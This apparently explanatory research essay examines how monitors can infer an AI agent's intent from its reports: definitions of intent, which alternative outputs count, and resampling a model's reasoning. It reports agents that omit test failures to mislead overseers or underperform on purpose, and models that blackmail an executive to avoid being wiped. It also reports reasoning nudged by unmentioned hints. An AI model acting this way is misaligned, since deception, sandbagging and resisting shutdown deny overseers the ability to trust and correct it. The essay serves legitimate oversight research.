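Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, avoids payoffs by comparing probabilities. Take an agent in some state of the world and a possible goal, such as a collision. P_agent is the probability that the agent's policy reaches the goal, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set achieves. Then

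agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the choice of policy affects whether the agent reaches the goal. The quotient measures how close the agent comes to doing all it could to reach it.

Suppose a car has a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian from its current position, and under the comparison policies that chance ranges from 10% to 90%. Agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.25, so the car is behaving more like one avoiding the pedestrian than one aiming for them. Over a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, weighted by agency. If the car's next state has an agency of 0.2 and a quotient of 1, the overall quotient is only 0.4, because the car's choices made little difference in that second state.

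If agency is high enough, a high quotient is evidence that the agent intended the goal and a low one is evidence that it didn't. The thresholds can depend on the standard of proof, which is stricter in a criminal trial than in a civil one. If the evidence is inconclusive, the method generates variations on the case, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier, and adds the results to the evidence.

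The quotient depends heavily on the comparison set. Cano Córdoba would exclude cars that drive unreasonably slowly, for example. If also excluding policies that swerve towards pedestrians lowered the maximum in the first state from 90% to 40%, the same driving would have a quotient of 0.67 instead of 0.25. One can calculate a driving model's quotient for each choice of set, but it is hard to say which outputs belong in the set for a language model.

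### The plane bomber

A legal example shows a deeper difference between securing outcomes and comparing probabilities. In a case from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes.

In Ashton's version, the bomber owns the plane and chooses between planting the bomb and going shopping. The insurance is worth 100 points to him, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths have a negative value, say −10. If the bomb is sure to work, planting it is worth 90.

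| Outcome secured | Value of going shopping |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Insurance payout | 101 |
| Explosion, which brings the payout and the deaths | 91 |
| Deaths alone | −9 |

If the owner were going to get the payout anyway, he would rather go shopping, so he intends the payout. He also intends the explosion, as a means to the payout. But he doesn't intend the deaths, because he would have no reason to go shopping even if they were going to happen anyway.

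This result depends on which smaller sets of outcomes the definition checks. If both the deaths and the payout are guaranteed, shopping is worth 91 points, which satisfies the inequality. The deaths still don't count as intended, because guaranteeing the payout alone also satisfies it. But Ashton's statement of the definition checks only smaller sets that contain the outcome in question. This excludes the payout alone, so the deaths count as intended. Getting the result he reports requires checking every smaller set, as Ward and colleagues do.

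Ashton accepts that the deaths are not directly intended, but objects that a definition of intent can't cover only direct intent. If it did, anyone accused of a crime could say that the harm was only a side effect. English law allows a jury to find the intent needed for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*.

Ashton adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. An agent that intends some outcome by its action also obliquely intends a separate side effect if either

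P(side effect | action) > C

or

P(side effect | action and intended outcome) > C

where C is a threshold such as 0.99. The second condition covers a bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the owner gets his payout, they will be dead. Without this condition, he could escape a finding of intent by using an unreliable bomb.

The formula is easier to apply than the definition of direct intent because it doesn't mention the agent's payoffs. But it also doesn't compare the action with any alternative, so it counts too much as intended. Ashton himself says that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Taken literally, the formula would also cover anything that was going to happen whatever the agent did. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) avoids this by requiring that the action cause the side effect. Ashton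 also discusses a father who throws his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. One proposed amendment to the law would not count a result as intended if the person's purpose was to avoid it.

Oblique intent may be the more useful notion for an overseer. Suppose the agent that left out the test failures only to be brief knew that the overseer would almost certainly conclude that everything worked. It then misled the overseer knowingly, which is a good reason to change its instructions or training. This holds even though the agent didn't omit the failures in order to mislead, and so wasn't concealing anything in the sense of the login example.

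Definitions that compare only the probability of an outcome can't distinguish the bomber's aim from a side effect. Planting the bomb makes the passengers' deaths as likely as any available policy could, so Cano Córdoba's intention quotient for the deaths is 1, the same as for the payout. Cano Córdoba claims only to measure evidence of intention, and notes that a high value in a single state may have another explanation. Looking at more states would help here only if the bomber could get the money without killing anyone in at least one of them.

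Ashton's definition of direct intent in the paper on algorithms has the same problem. It lets an observer infer that an agent aimed at a foreseeable result if some other action was less likely to cause it. He defends this by saying that courts make the same inference when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But going shopping would also have been less likely to kill the passengers, so their deaths would be directly intended, and a separate notion of oblique intent would be unnecessary.

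Securing an outcome avoids this problem but creates another. Applying the test requires saying how much the owner would value an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded, and Ashton doubts that payoffs make sense in such impossible situations. The difficulty is smaller for a coding agent, since an overseer can actually accept its work before reading the report.

### When the agent had no alternative

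In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man named Jones who decides, for his own reasons, to do something that another man, Black, wants him to do. If Jones had been about to decide otherwise, Black would have stepped in and made him do it. Jones doesn't know this, and Black never has to step in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but it is just as natural to say that Jones acted intentionally.

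Jones's case is awkward for definitions that compare an action with alternatives. The first condition in Ashton's definition of direct intent is that the agent could have chosen other actions. Jones could not have, so by that condition he intended nothing.

Ward and colleagues' first definition can handle this case because it uses the agent's own model of the world. Jones believes he could refuse, so refusing belongs in his reference set, and we can ask whether refusing would have been just as good for him if the outcome were guaranteed.

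A variation is harder for Ward and colleagues. Suppose Jones knows that Black will make him kill an enemy if he hesitates, but Jones hates the man and kills him gladly. The enemy would have died whichever policy Jones chose, and Jones knows it, so by their theorem he didn't intentionally cause the death, which seems wrong. One could reply that Jones intended to kill the man of his own accord, but the model would then need a separate variable for whether Black had forced him.

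Cano Córdoba's measure gives no answer in either version, because when every policy leads to the same result, agency is zero and the quotient is zero divided by zero. This is reasonable for a method based only on behaviour, since nothing in the result distinguishes a willing Jones from a forced one. An observer would be wrong to conclude from the undefined quotient that Jones had no intention.

Suppose a faulty filter deletes any mention of failed tests from an AI agent's reports. The agent doesn't know about the filter, and it leaves the failures out of its draft. The overseer could not have received a report that mentioned them, but the agent may still have omitted them to get its work accepted. To find out why the agent omitted them, a monitor should compare the draft with the reports the agent believed it could send.

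### What people infer from the available options

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher showed that people judge an action by its alternatives even when money is at stake. They used a version of the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a division of 10 points and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

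The proposer had only two divisions to choose from. One always gave 8 points to the proposer and 2 to the responder. The other varied from game to game, and the responder knew what it was.

| Other division the proposer could have offered | Responders who rejected the 8/2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5 for the proposer, 5 for the responder | 44.4% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 26.7% |
| No other division (8/2 was the only choice) | 18% |
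| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 8.9% |

The offer was 8/2 in every row, and a responder who rejected it always gave up 2 points. Yet responders were about five times as likely to reject it when the proposer could have split the points equally as when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. If responders had looked only at the offer, they would have made the same decision each time.

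Responders reacted to more than intentions. In the game with no choice, proposers couldn't have offered anything else, yet 18% of responders rejected the offer, perhaps because they disliked the unequal result itself. Compared with that baseline, the rejection rate was about 26 percentage points higher when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and half as high when the proposer could have offered a 10/0 split.

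These figures are evidence of how people attribute intentions, not of what the proposers intended. A proposer who offered 8/2 when the alternative was 10/0 might have wanted to be kind, or might have expected the responder to reject an offer of nothing. Responders treated the offer more leniently without knowing which. Similarly, an overseer may be more suspicious of a bare login report when the agent could easily have mentioned the failures, but that suspicion doesn't show what the agent intended.

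To learn why a proposer made an offer, an experimenter would have to change the proposer's situation, for example by taking away the responder's power to reject. A proposer who had offered 8/2 and now takes all 10 points was probably trying to avoid rejection. One who still leaves the responder 2 points must have had some other reason.

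## Which outputs count as ones the system could have produced?

In the ultimatum game, the experimenters fixed the proposer's options and told the responder what they were. An overseer reading an agent's report has no such list. The definitions of intention that use a reference set don't specify which outputs belong in it, so the overseer has to choose, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the intent behind the same report.

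Suppose an overseer asks a coding agent to repair a website's payment page, and after an hour the agent writes, "I could not complete the task." A monitor could compare this message with four sets of alternatives. (The findings are invented. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or training to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default.)

| Alternative set | What the monitor finds | Verdict it suggests |
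|---|---|---|
| Outputs the agent samples with appreciable probability | 2 of 100 new runs complete the repair | The agent can't do this task |
| Outputs it is capable of with better elicitation | 70 of 100 runs complete the repair | The agent held back |
| Outputs its instructions allowed | Every completed repair edited the live customer database, which the instructions forbade | The agent was right to stop |
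| Outputs a trusted reference model would give | 90 of 100 runs also stop, and 85 of those explain why | The agent should have given its reason |

All four findings could be true of the same agent. The first suggests inability and the second suggests underperformance, but the agent stopped because of a rule, so both conclusions are wrong here. We still need to explain why it wrote "could not" without mentioning the rule.

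The sampled outputs show the agent's policy, but not what it could do if asked differently. Better elicitation can show this, although training on many solved examples may teach a skill that the agent didn't have when it wrote the message. The instructions determine what an overseer can fairly blame the agent for, but they also allow flawless repairs that no existing system could make. To accuse the agent of failing on purpose, a monitor needs an alternative that the agent was able to produce and that its instructions allowed, and in this case there is none.

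The reference model comes closest to providing what Bayes' rule requires, an estimate of how often a candid agent would write the same message. A monitor can't get this estimate by rerunning the suspect agent. The estimate is only as good as the match between the two models. Overseers often trust a model because it is too weak to do much harm, and a weak model's failure is little evidence that a stronger one had to fail.

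### What a sampled model "would have" output

The first set needs a cut-off, because a model that samples its words gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The set also depends on the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always gives the same output for a given prompt, so the set effectively has one member.

A further difficulty is what it means to say that a sampled model would have written something else. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers questions of the form "Given this prompt and this output, what might the output have been if the prompt had been different?" His answer is to run the model on the other prompt:

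P(other output, had the prompt been different | what actually happened) = P(other output | different prompt)

The model's actual output gives us no further information about what it would have written after another prompt.

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. had proposed a different method, which keeps the random draws fixed and changes only the prompt. Suppose an agent mentions failed tests in half its runs, whether or not the overseer has read the log. In one run, the overseer hasn't read the log and the agent leaves the failures out. On Beckers's account, there is a 50% probability that the agent would have mentioned them if the overseer had read the log.

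With the random draws fixed, the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. One program might use low numbers for "mention" under both prompts, so the agent would certainly have left the failures out again. Another might use low numbers for "mention" under one prompt and high numbers under the other, so the agent would certainly have mentioned them. Ordinary sampling can't distinguish the two programs because they produce the same frequencies.

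Beckers argues that such details aren't part of what people mean by the model. If the software takes its random numbers from the clock, the answer could depend on which day someone ran the model. He accepts that fixed draws are useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples. But the earlier method is designed to favour outputs close to the actual one, which is unhelpful for finding prompt changes that make a difference.

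A monitor mostly doesn't need fixed draws to infer intent. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the agent's selection rule, which the output frequencies under each prompt describe. A claim about one occasion is harder to support. If the agent mentions the failures in 60% of altered runs, the monitor can't say that this report would have mentioned them.

Beckers's account also treats an unchanged prompt differently from a changed one. If the prompt had been the same, the model would have given the output it actually gave. Resampling from the same prompt therefore shows what the model might write on another occasion, which is evidence about its policy.

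### The symmetry problem

A monitor can't avoid choosing a set of outputs by including everything the agent could have said. Linguists have found that this fails even for a single short sentence.

Readers of "Some of the tests failed" infer that not all of them did, because the agent could have written "All of the tests failed". But the agent could also have written "Some but not all of the tests failed", which is also more informative, so by the same reasoning readers should infer that this is false too. If some tests failed, though, one of the two stronger sentences must be true. Readers can conclude only that the agent doesn't know which, so they can't infer "not all". This is the *symmetry problem*, and it is general because any stronger alternative has a partner that cancels the inference drawn from it.

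The Rational Speech Act model gives the same result. With two sentences to choose from and α at 1, the listener's belief in "not all" was 3/4. If the agent can also write "some but not all failed", it writes the plain "some failed" one time in three, whether only some of its tests failed or all of them did. The listener's belief in "not all" therefore falls back to 1/2, the value given by the literal meaning alone.

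The login report has this problem too. Readers will suspect that other tests failed if they compare "The login tests pass" with "All the tests pass", but they will conclude that none did if they compare it with "The login tests pass, but others fail".

The linguist Roni Katzir proposed a structural answer in 2007. *Structurally-Defined Alternatives*, a documentation page for the linguistics software library Linglib, explains that a sentence's alternatives are those one can build from it by deleting parts, contracting its structure or substituting items. Replacing "some" with "all" is a substitution, so "All of the tests failed" counts as an alternative, while "some but not all" is excluded because it adds material. *On breaking symmetry by complexity* (Feinmann, 2025) sums up the principle using a sentence about Julia eating some of the cookies, where "all" is an alternative because it is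 no more complex than "some". On this view, the reader of the login report should compare it with "All the tests pass" and suspect other failures.

Later work disputes that structure alone determines which alternatives count. Swanson, in *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR*, gives three examples where, he argues, complexity doesn't affect what listeners infer, and he doubts that any single factor determines it. *The symmetry problem*, a review, finds that the structural approach sometimes produces too many alternative words and sometimes too few. Haslinger and Schmitt (2025), in *Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking*, discuss an account in which similarity to the original sentence matters more than complexity, and matters only when two alternatives would otherwise cancel each other out. They find that relevance sometimes decides between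 the two alternatives instead.

*Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives* (Schwarz and Wagner, 2026) restricts which conclusions listeners may draw, not which alternatives they consider. A listener may not read an extra meaning into a sentence if an equally simple sentence would have expressed the combined meaning outright. Reading "not all" into "some" gives "some but not all", which has no equally simple expression, so the rule allows the inference. Reading "all" into "some" gives "all", which the speaker could have said just as simply, so the rule blocks the inference.

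These theories concern human speakers, for whom extra words take effort. A few more words take very little effort for an agent that routinely writes three-page reports, so a monitor has less reason to exclude the longer sentence from the alternatives. It could instead estimate how likely the agent was to consider each alternative. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) proposes that human listeners do something like this, using the context and the grammar. If there is a 50% chance that the agent considered "some but not all failed", the belief in "not all" is 2/3, between the 3/4 and the 1/2 above.

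### Using language models to list the alternatives

Experimenters usually write the list of alternatives by hand, which is impractical for thousands of free-text reports. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) tests whether language models can write the list instead. Its framework, SAGE, has three kinds of module. *Proposers* are language models that generate alternatives, *evaluators* judge them (usually also by asking a language model), and *selectors* apply fixed rules to the results.

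One test used sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". Listeners normally infer that the killing was unusual in some way, since "killed the sheriff" would have been simpler. SAGE first generated ordinary ways to describe a typical killing and an unusual one. It then ruled out a meaning if any of its descriptions was simpler than the original sentence. Across 15 such stories, SAGE chose the unusual meaning about 80% of the time, while the same language model, when asked directly, almost always chose the typical one. For plain sentences like "Black Bart killed the sheriff", the model was nearly always right when asked directly, and SAGE was right about 80% of the time.

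The proposers were more reliable than the evaluators. People rated the proposers' sentences about as natural as matching ones that the researchers had written. The evaluators did well on intuitive questions, such as which of two situations is more typical, but worse on theoretical ones. When the task was to describe an object so that a listener could pick it out, SAGE often kept adding detail to a description that already worked, apparently because the evaluator hadn't recognised that it did. In another task, the evaluator judged that speakers had broken almost all of Grice's conversational rules, while people were more reluctant to find violations.

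Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, all well behind the best models available in late 2026. They also adjusted some of the prompts during development. In the one task that used all three models, SAGE mainly helped the two weaker ones. The difference between proposing and judging may have narrowed since.

A monitor could have a language model suggest what an agent might have written, then check separately which suggestions were true, permitted and within the agent's abilities. It would also have to remove duplicates, because the model can suggest the same alternative in several wordings, as Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed. Duplicates matter if the monitor assumes that an agent picks equally good options equally often. With two such options, each has a probability of 1/2. If the model lists one of them in three wordings, the probability of the other drops to 1/4,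 although the agent still has only two options.

### Inferring a goal from a choice

Robotics researchers have studied how an observer can infer goals from a choice and an assumed set of options. The observer is usually a robot learning what a person wants, but the same reasoning applies when a person observes a machine. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the formula for the dot in the maze to many kinds of human behaviour, with rewards in place of costs. The reward measures how well an option serves the goal, and the denominator includes all the options the person had. The robot also needs a *grounding function* to translate each option into robot behaviour that it can evaluate.

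Suppose a person can either switch the robot off or do nothing, and switches it off. The robot interprets switching it off as choosing "what I did so far, followed by standing still", and doing nothing as choosing "what I was about to do". It infers that the person preferred the first, so what it was about to do was probably bad.

The inference depends on the person having had both options. If someone in the room doesn't press the switch, this is some evidence that they approve. If they were out of the room, doing nothing was their only option, so its probability was 1 whatever they wanted, and the robot should learn nothing from it. Jeon and colleagues warn that it is risky to rely on a set of options that nobody observes directly, because the robot may get the set wrong.

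Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot infers a person's preferences from their choices but is wrong about which options they were choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

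They tested such errors in four simulated grids, where a simulated person showed a robot a route to a goal past patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one set, but the robot assumed the choice came from a different set. *Regret* is how much less reward the robot earned by acting on what it inferred than it would have earned by inferring from the correct set, so negative regret means the error helped.

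| The robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Was the best option really available? | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Larger | No | 0.228 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

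The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. The person may have had only two terrible routes and picked the less terrible one. If the robot's set leaves out the worse route and includes several better ones that the person never had, the robot concludes that the person likes lava.

The same thing can happen with "I could not complete the task". Suppose that the agent's only other option was to submit a repair that corrupts customer records, but the monitor wrongly assumes that it could have submitted a working repair or a partial one with notes. Let a helpful agent value the working repair at 3, the partial one at 2, the message at 0 and the corrupting repair at −5, and let an obstructive agent have the same values with the signs reversed. Suppose also that 5% of agents are obstructive and that β, which sets how reliably an agent picks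 the option it values most, is 1. The message then lowers the probability that the agent is obstructive to below 0.1% under the real options, but raises it to about 56% under the options the monitor assumes.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large set, since this makes the disastrous last row less likely. But each impressive output that a monitor wrongly adds to an agent's options makes its actual output look more like a deliberate choice to do worse. This is the error in the fourth row, where the observer's set is too large and includes something better that the chooser never had. The peanut example belongs in that row, as does Freedman and colleagues' experiment with a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret was 0.666.

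One kind of error is easy to notice, because a choice outside the assumed set shows that the set was wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the observer then fall back on some safe default. Their other results come from small artificial grids, mostly with randomly generated sets, so the figures are better evidence of which errors are dangerous than of how common they are.

### When the menu changes the choice

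The formula assumes that an option's value doesn't depend on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that this can fail for sensible people. Someone at dinner may decline the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but take an apple if there are two. Adding a second apple, which the person doesn't take, reverses their preference for nothing over an apple.

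Sen also described someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person may prefer to go home. They never wanted cocaine, but they learn something about the acquaintance from the offer.

The same effect can occur when a monitor tests an agent by adding an option. Suppose an agent can either finish a task or ask for permission first, and normally finishes. The monitor adds a button that deletes the audit log. If the agent now asks for permission, it may have inferred from the button that the job is sensitive or that someone is testing it. Its choice with the button present is then weak evidence of what it prefers without the button.

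An observer can keep the formula by describing the options in more detail, so that "taking the last apple" is a different option from "taking one of two apples". But the detail needs a limit. If every option counts as new whenever the menu changes, the formula is consistent with any pattern of choices and can't be used to predict them.

### Separating goals from errors

Even a correct set of options may not settle what a system wants, because it might have chosen badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair: a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns what it wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

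p(R) = policy

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so observed behaviour rules out no goal. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is. At least three simple pairs fit any behaviour at all:

- an agent that wants nothing and follows the policy regardless
- an agent that wants to do exactly what it does, and does it
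- an agent that wants the opposite and always picks the worst action for its goal

An agent that writes "I could not complete the task" may have tried to complete it and failed, or may have failed on purpose. More observations won't help us tell which, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that pairs like the three above are among the simplest. A sensible account of a person's goals and biases takes longer to describe. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the description, so a theory and its opposite are about equally simple.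 The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the goal or the planner that can't be derived from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

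This limits the behavioural notion of intent but doesn't make it useless. A monitor can still observe whether an agent's report changes once the overseer has accepted its work. To infer from such a change that the agent wanted acceptance, the monitor must also assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Ward and colleagues made a strong version of this assumption by requiring the agent to choose the best policy after every change to its environment. When an agent fails a task, the most important assumption is how likely it was to succeed if it tried, which an overseer can partly test.

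### Unable or unwilling

People adjust for a speaker's ability when they interpret an omission. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, by Fairchild and colleagues, a speaker looked in a refrigerator and said, "there are bananas and apples", without mentioning the pears. Participants wrote down why they thought the speaker had left out the pears. They blamed inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker wasn't a native speaker.

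In an earlier experiment, the sentence "some people have noses with two nostrils" made more sense to participants when they thought a non-native speaker had written it. When both speakers had moved from China, participants were this lenient only with the one described as having a strong accent. They seem to have been judging the speaker's command of English rather than the speaker's origin.

Listeners also consider which mistakes a speaker is likely to make. English speakers of Spanish often get the gender of an article wrong, but seldom put a plural article before a singular noun. Caffarra and Martin recorded the brain activity of Spanish listeners and found that when a speaker with a British accent made the common mistake, it didn't produce the response usually associated with repairing a faulty sentence. The rare mistake still produced it, though later than usual. A monitor could similarly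 treat a model's typical failures as weaker evidence of intent than its unusual ones.

These experiments measured what listeners assumed but didn't test whether they were right. Making the same assumptions about a language model could mislead an overseer, because the model's prose is as fluent when it fails at a task as when it succeeds. An overseer who takes fluency as a sign of general competence may conclude that the model was unwilling to do a task it was unable to do.

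Before alleging that an agent underperformed on purpose, an overseer needs to know how often the agent would succeed if it tried. Suppose 5% of agents always fail a certain task on purpose, while the rest try their best.

| Success rate of agents that try | Probability that a failure was deliberate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 30% | 7% |

The message "I could not complete the task" raises the overseer's estimate of the probability of deliberate failure to slightly above 50% in the first row, but hardly changes it in the last. Without a measured success rate, the overseer cannot tell which row applies.

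The measurement has to match the task. An agent that repairs 95% of payment pages might still fail on every page built with one old piece of software, and the overall rate would make those honest failures look suspicious. The tools, time limit and instructions should match too. If the agent completed similar repairs only when it was allowed to edit the live database, those successes don't show that it could have completed this one without editing it.

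Success on such a test is more informative than failure. An agent that completes a task within the rules has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have taken a test that didn't bring it out. A low score is therefore only a lower limit on what the agent can do. An overseer should be slow to accuse a low-scoring agent of holding back, but shouldn't treat the score as proof that the agent is incapable of something dangerous.

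## What do repeated and altered runs reveal about why a model answered as it did?

An overseer who knows that an agent could have completed a task still doesn't know why it stopped. To find out, the overseer can change something the agent read or wrote, rerun it and see whether the outcome changes. Researchers have changed single words, sentences in a model's reasoning and details in its instructions.

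### One word rather than another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The usual methods for finding which input words matter tend to pick out the last one, "from". That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why that word is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

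Yin and Neubig therefore applied Lipton's idea of contrastive explanation and asked why the model output "barking" rather than a specific alternative, the *foil*. The input word that mattered most was "dog" when the foil was "crying", but "stop" when the foil was "walking".

The most direct of their three methods erases an input word and measures how far the model's preference shrinks:

effect of a word = (score of "barking" − score of foil) with the word − (score of "barking" − score of foil) without it

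Suppose, using invented scores, that the model scores "barking" at 9 and "crying" at 6. Erasing "from" lowers both scores by 4, so the gap stays at 3 and "from" has no effect on the choice between them. Erasing "dog" brings both scores to 7, so the whole gap depends on "dog". The other two methods estimate such effects from how sensitive the scores are to small changes in each word, which takes less computation than running the model again for every word.

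Ten graduate students used the explanations to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% to 64.0% with ordinary ones and 64.6% to 65.6% with contrastive ones. Adding the contrast raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points, but the students called the erasure method's explanations useful 65% of the time when they were contrastive, compared with 47% when they were ordinary.

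Models now reason at length before they answer, so explaining one word explains only one step of that reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model screens CVs and found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. The sentence had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. The paper looked for the sentences that do have an effect.

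### Resampling a model's reasoning

The main case is a blackmail scenario adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and reads the company's email. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe and replace Alex at 5 p.m. Some models threaten to expose the affair.

Macar and colleagues took 20 such runs from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and tested the reasoning sentence by sentence:

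1. Keep everything the model wrote before the sentence, and let it continue from there 100 times.
2. Select the continuations that replace the sentence with one that means something different.
3. Compare how those runs end with how runs end when the original sentence stays in place.

Another language model sorted the endings into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The measure of a sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of results, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart:

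importance = D(endings without the sentence ‖ endings with the sentence)

After a sentence is removed, the model may write much the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculated importance using only runs in which the idea never returned. The results changed considerably from those of the simpler measure, which included runs in which it did return and rated every category of sentence about equally important.

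On the stricter measure, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect. They were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts, and their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate had been 50%, a divergence of that size would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points, too small for 100 runs to detect reliably for any single sentence. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had more effect.

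A monitor that believed the motive stated in the model's reasoning would have reported that the model blackmailed Kyle to survive. Macar and colleagues think that such statements work more like justifications added afterwards, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. If so, the monitor would have reported the wrong motive.

They call this a null finding, though, and it is weaker evidence about the motive than about the sentences. With "My survival takes precedence" deleted, the model still reads in the prompt that Kyle is about to wipe it, along with an instruction to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so it could act to survive without saying so.

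Removing one reason also shows little when a model has several, as Alice had for her donation to charity. A plan to blackmail someone is a step towards blackmail rather than a reason for it, so the importance of planning sentences does not point to a rival motive. To test whether the model aimed to survive, one would have to change the situation, for instance by adding an email showing that Kyle has already cancelled the wipe for good.

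### Why inserted sentences are a weaker test

Earlier researchers often tested a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this method with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario. They tested whether thoughts that might deter the model, such as doubts or ethical concerns, changed what it did. They wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from another model or a different run of the same model. To resample, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended thought.

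The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the new sentence. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
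| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, resampled at this point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The difference between inserted and resampled sentences was much larger by the end of the run. Inserted sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while some resampled sentences cut those rates by as much as 100%. Macar and colleagues attribute this to inserted text often not fitting the model's train of thought, so the model ignores it or soon overrides it.

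That seems likely, but the resampled sentences may also have differed in content. When the model writes its own expression of doubt, it can include a new plan ("this is risky, so I'll write to the board instead"), which a handwritten one may lack. Even so, a monitor shouldn't conclude that an idea is irrelevant because inserting a sentence about it has no effect. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect however they were added, so that result doesn't appear to depend on the method.

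### Adding a hint

The other approach is to change the prompt rather than the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the remark raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a run in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

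They then moved the reasoning from that run into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 endings after each sentence. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by any one sentence. The hint had also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", with which these models often begin a correction, appeared 30% less often in runs with the hint.

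Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. They argue that the model does work on the question, but the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. They point out that more than 80% of the time, such hints don't change the answer, which would be surprising if the model just adopted the suggestion and invented a justification. A monitor that looks for a sentence in which the model lies may therefore not find one.

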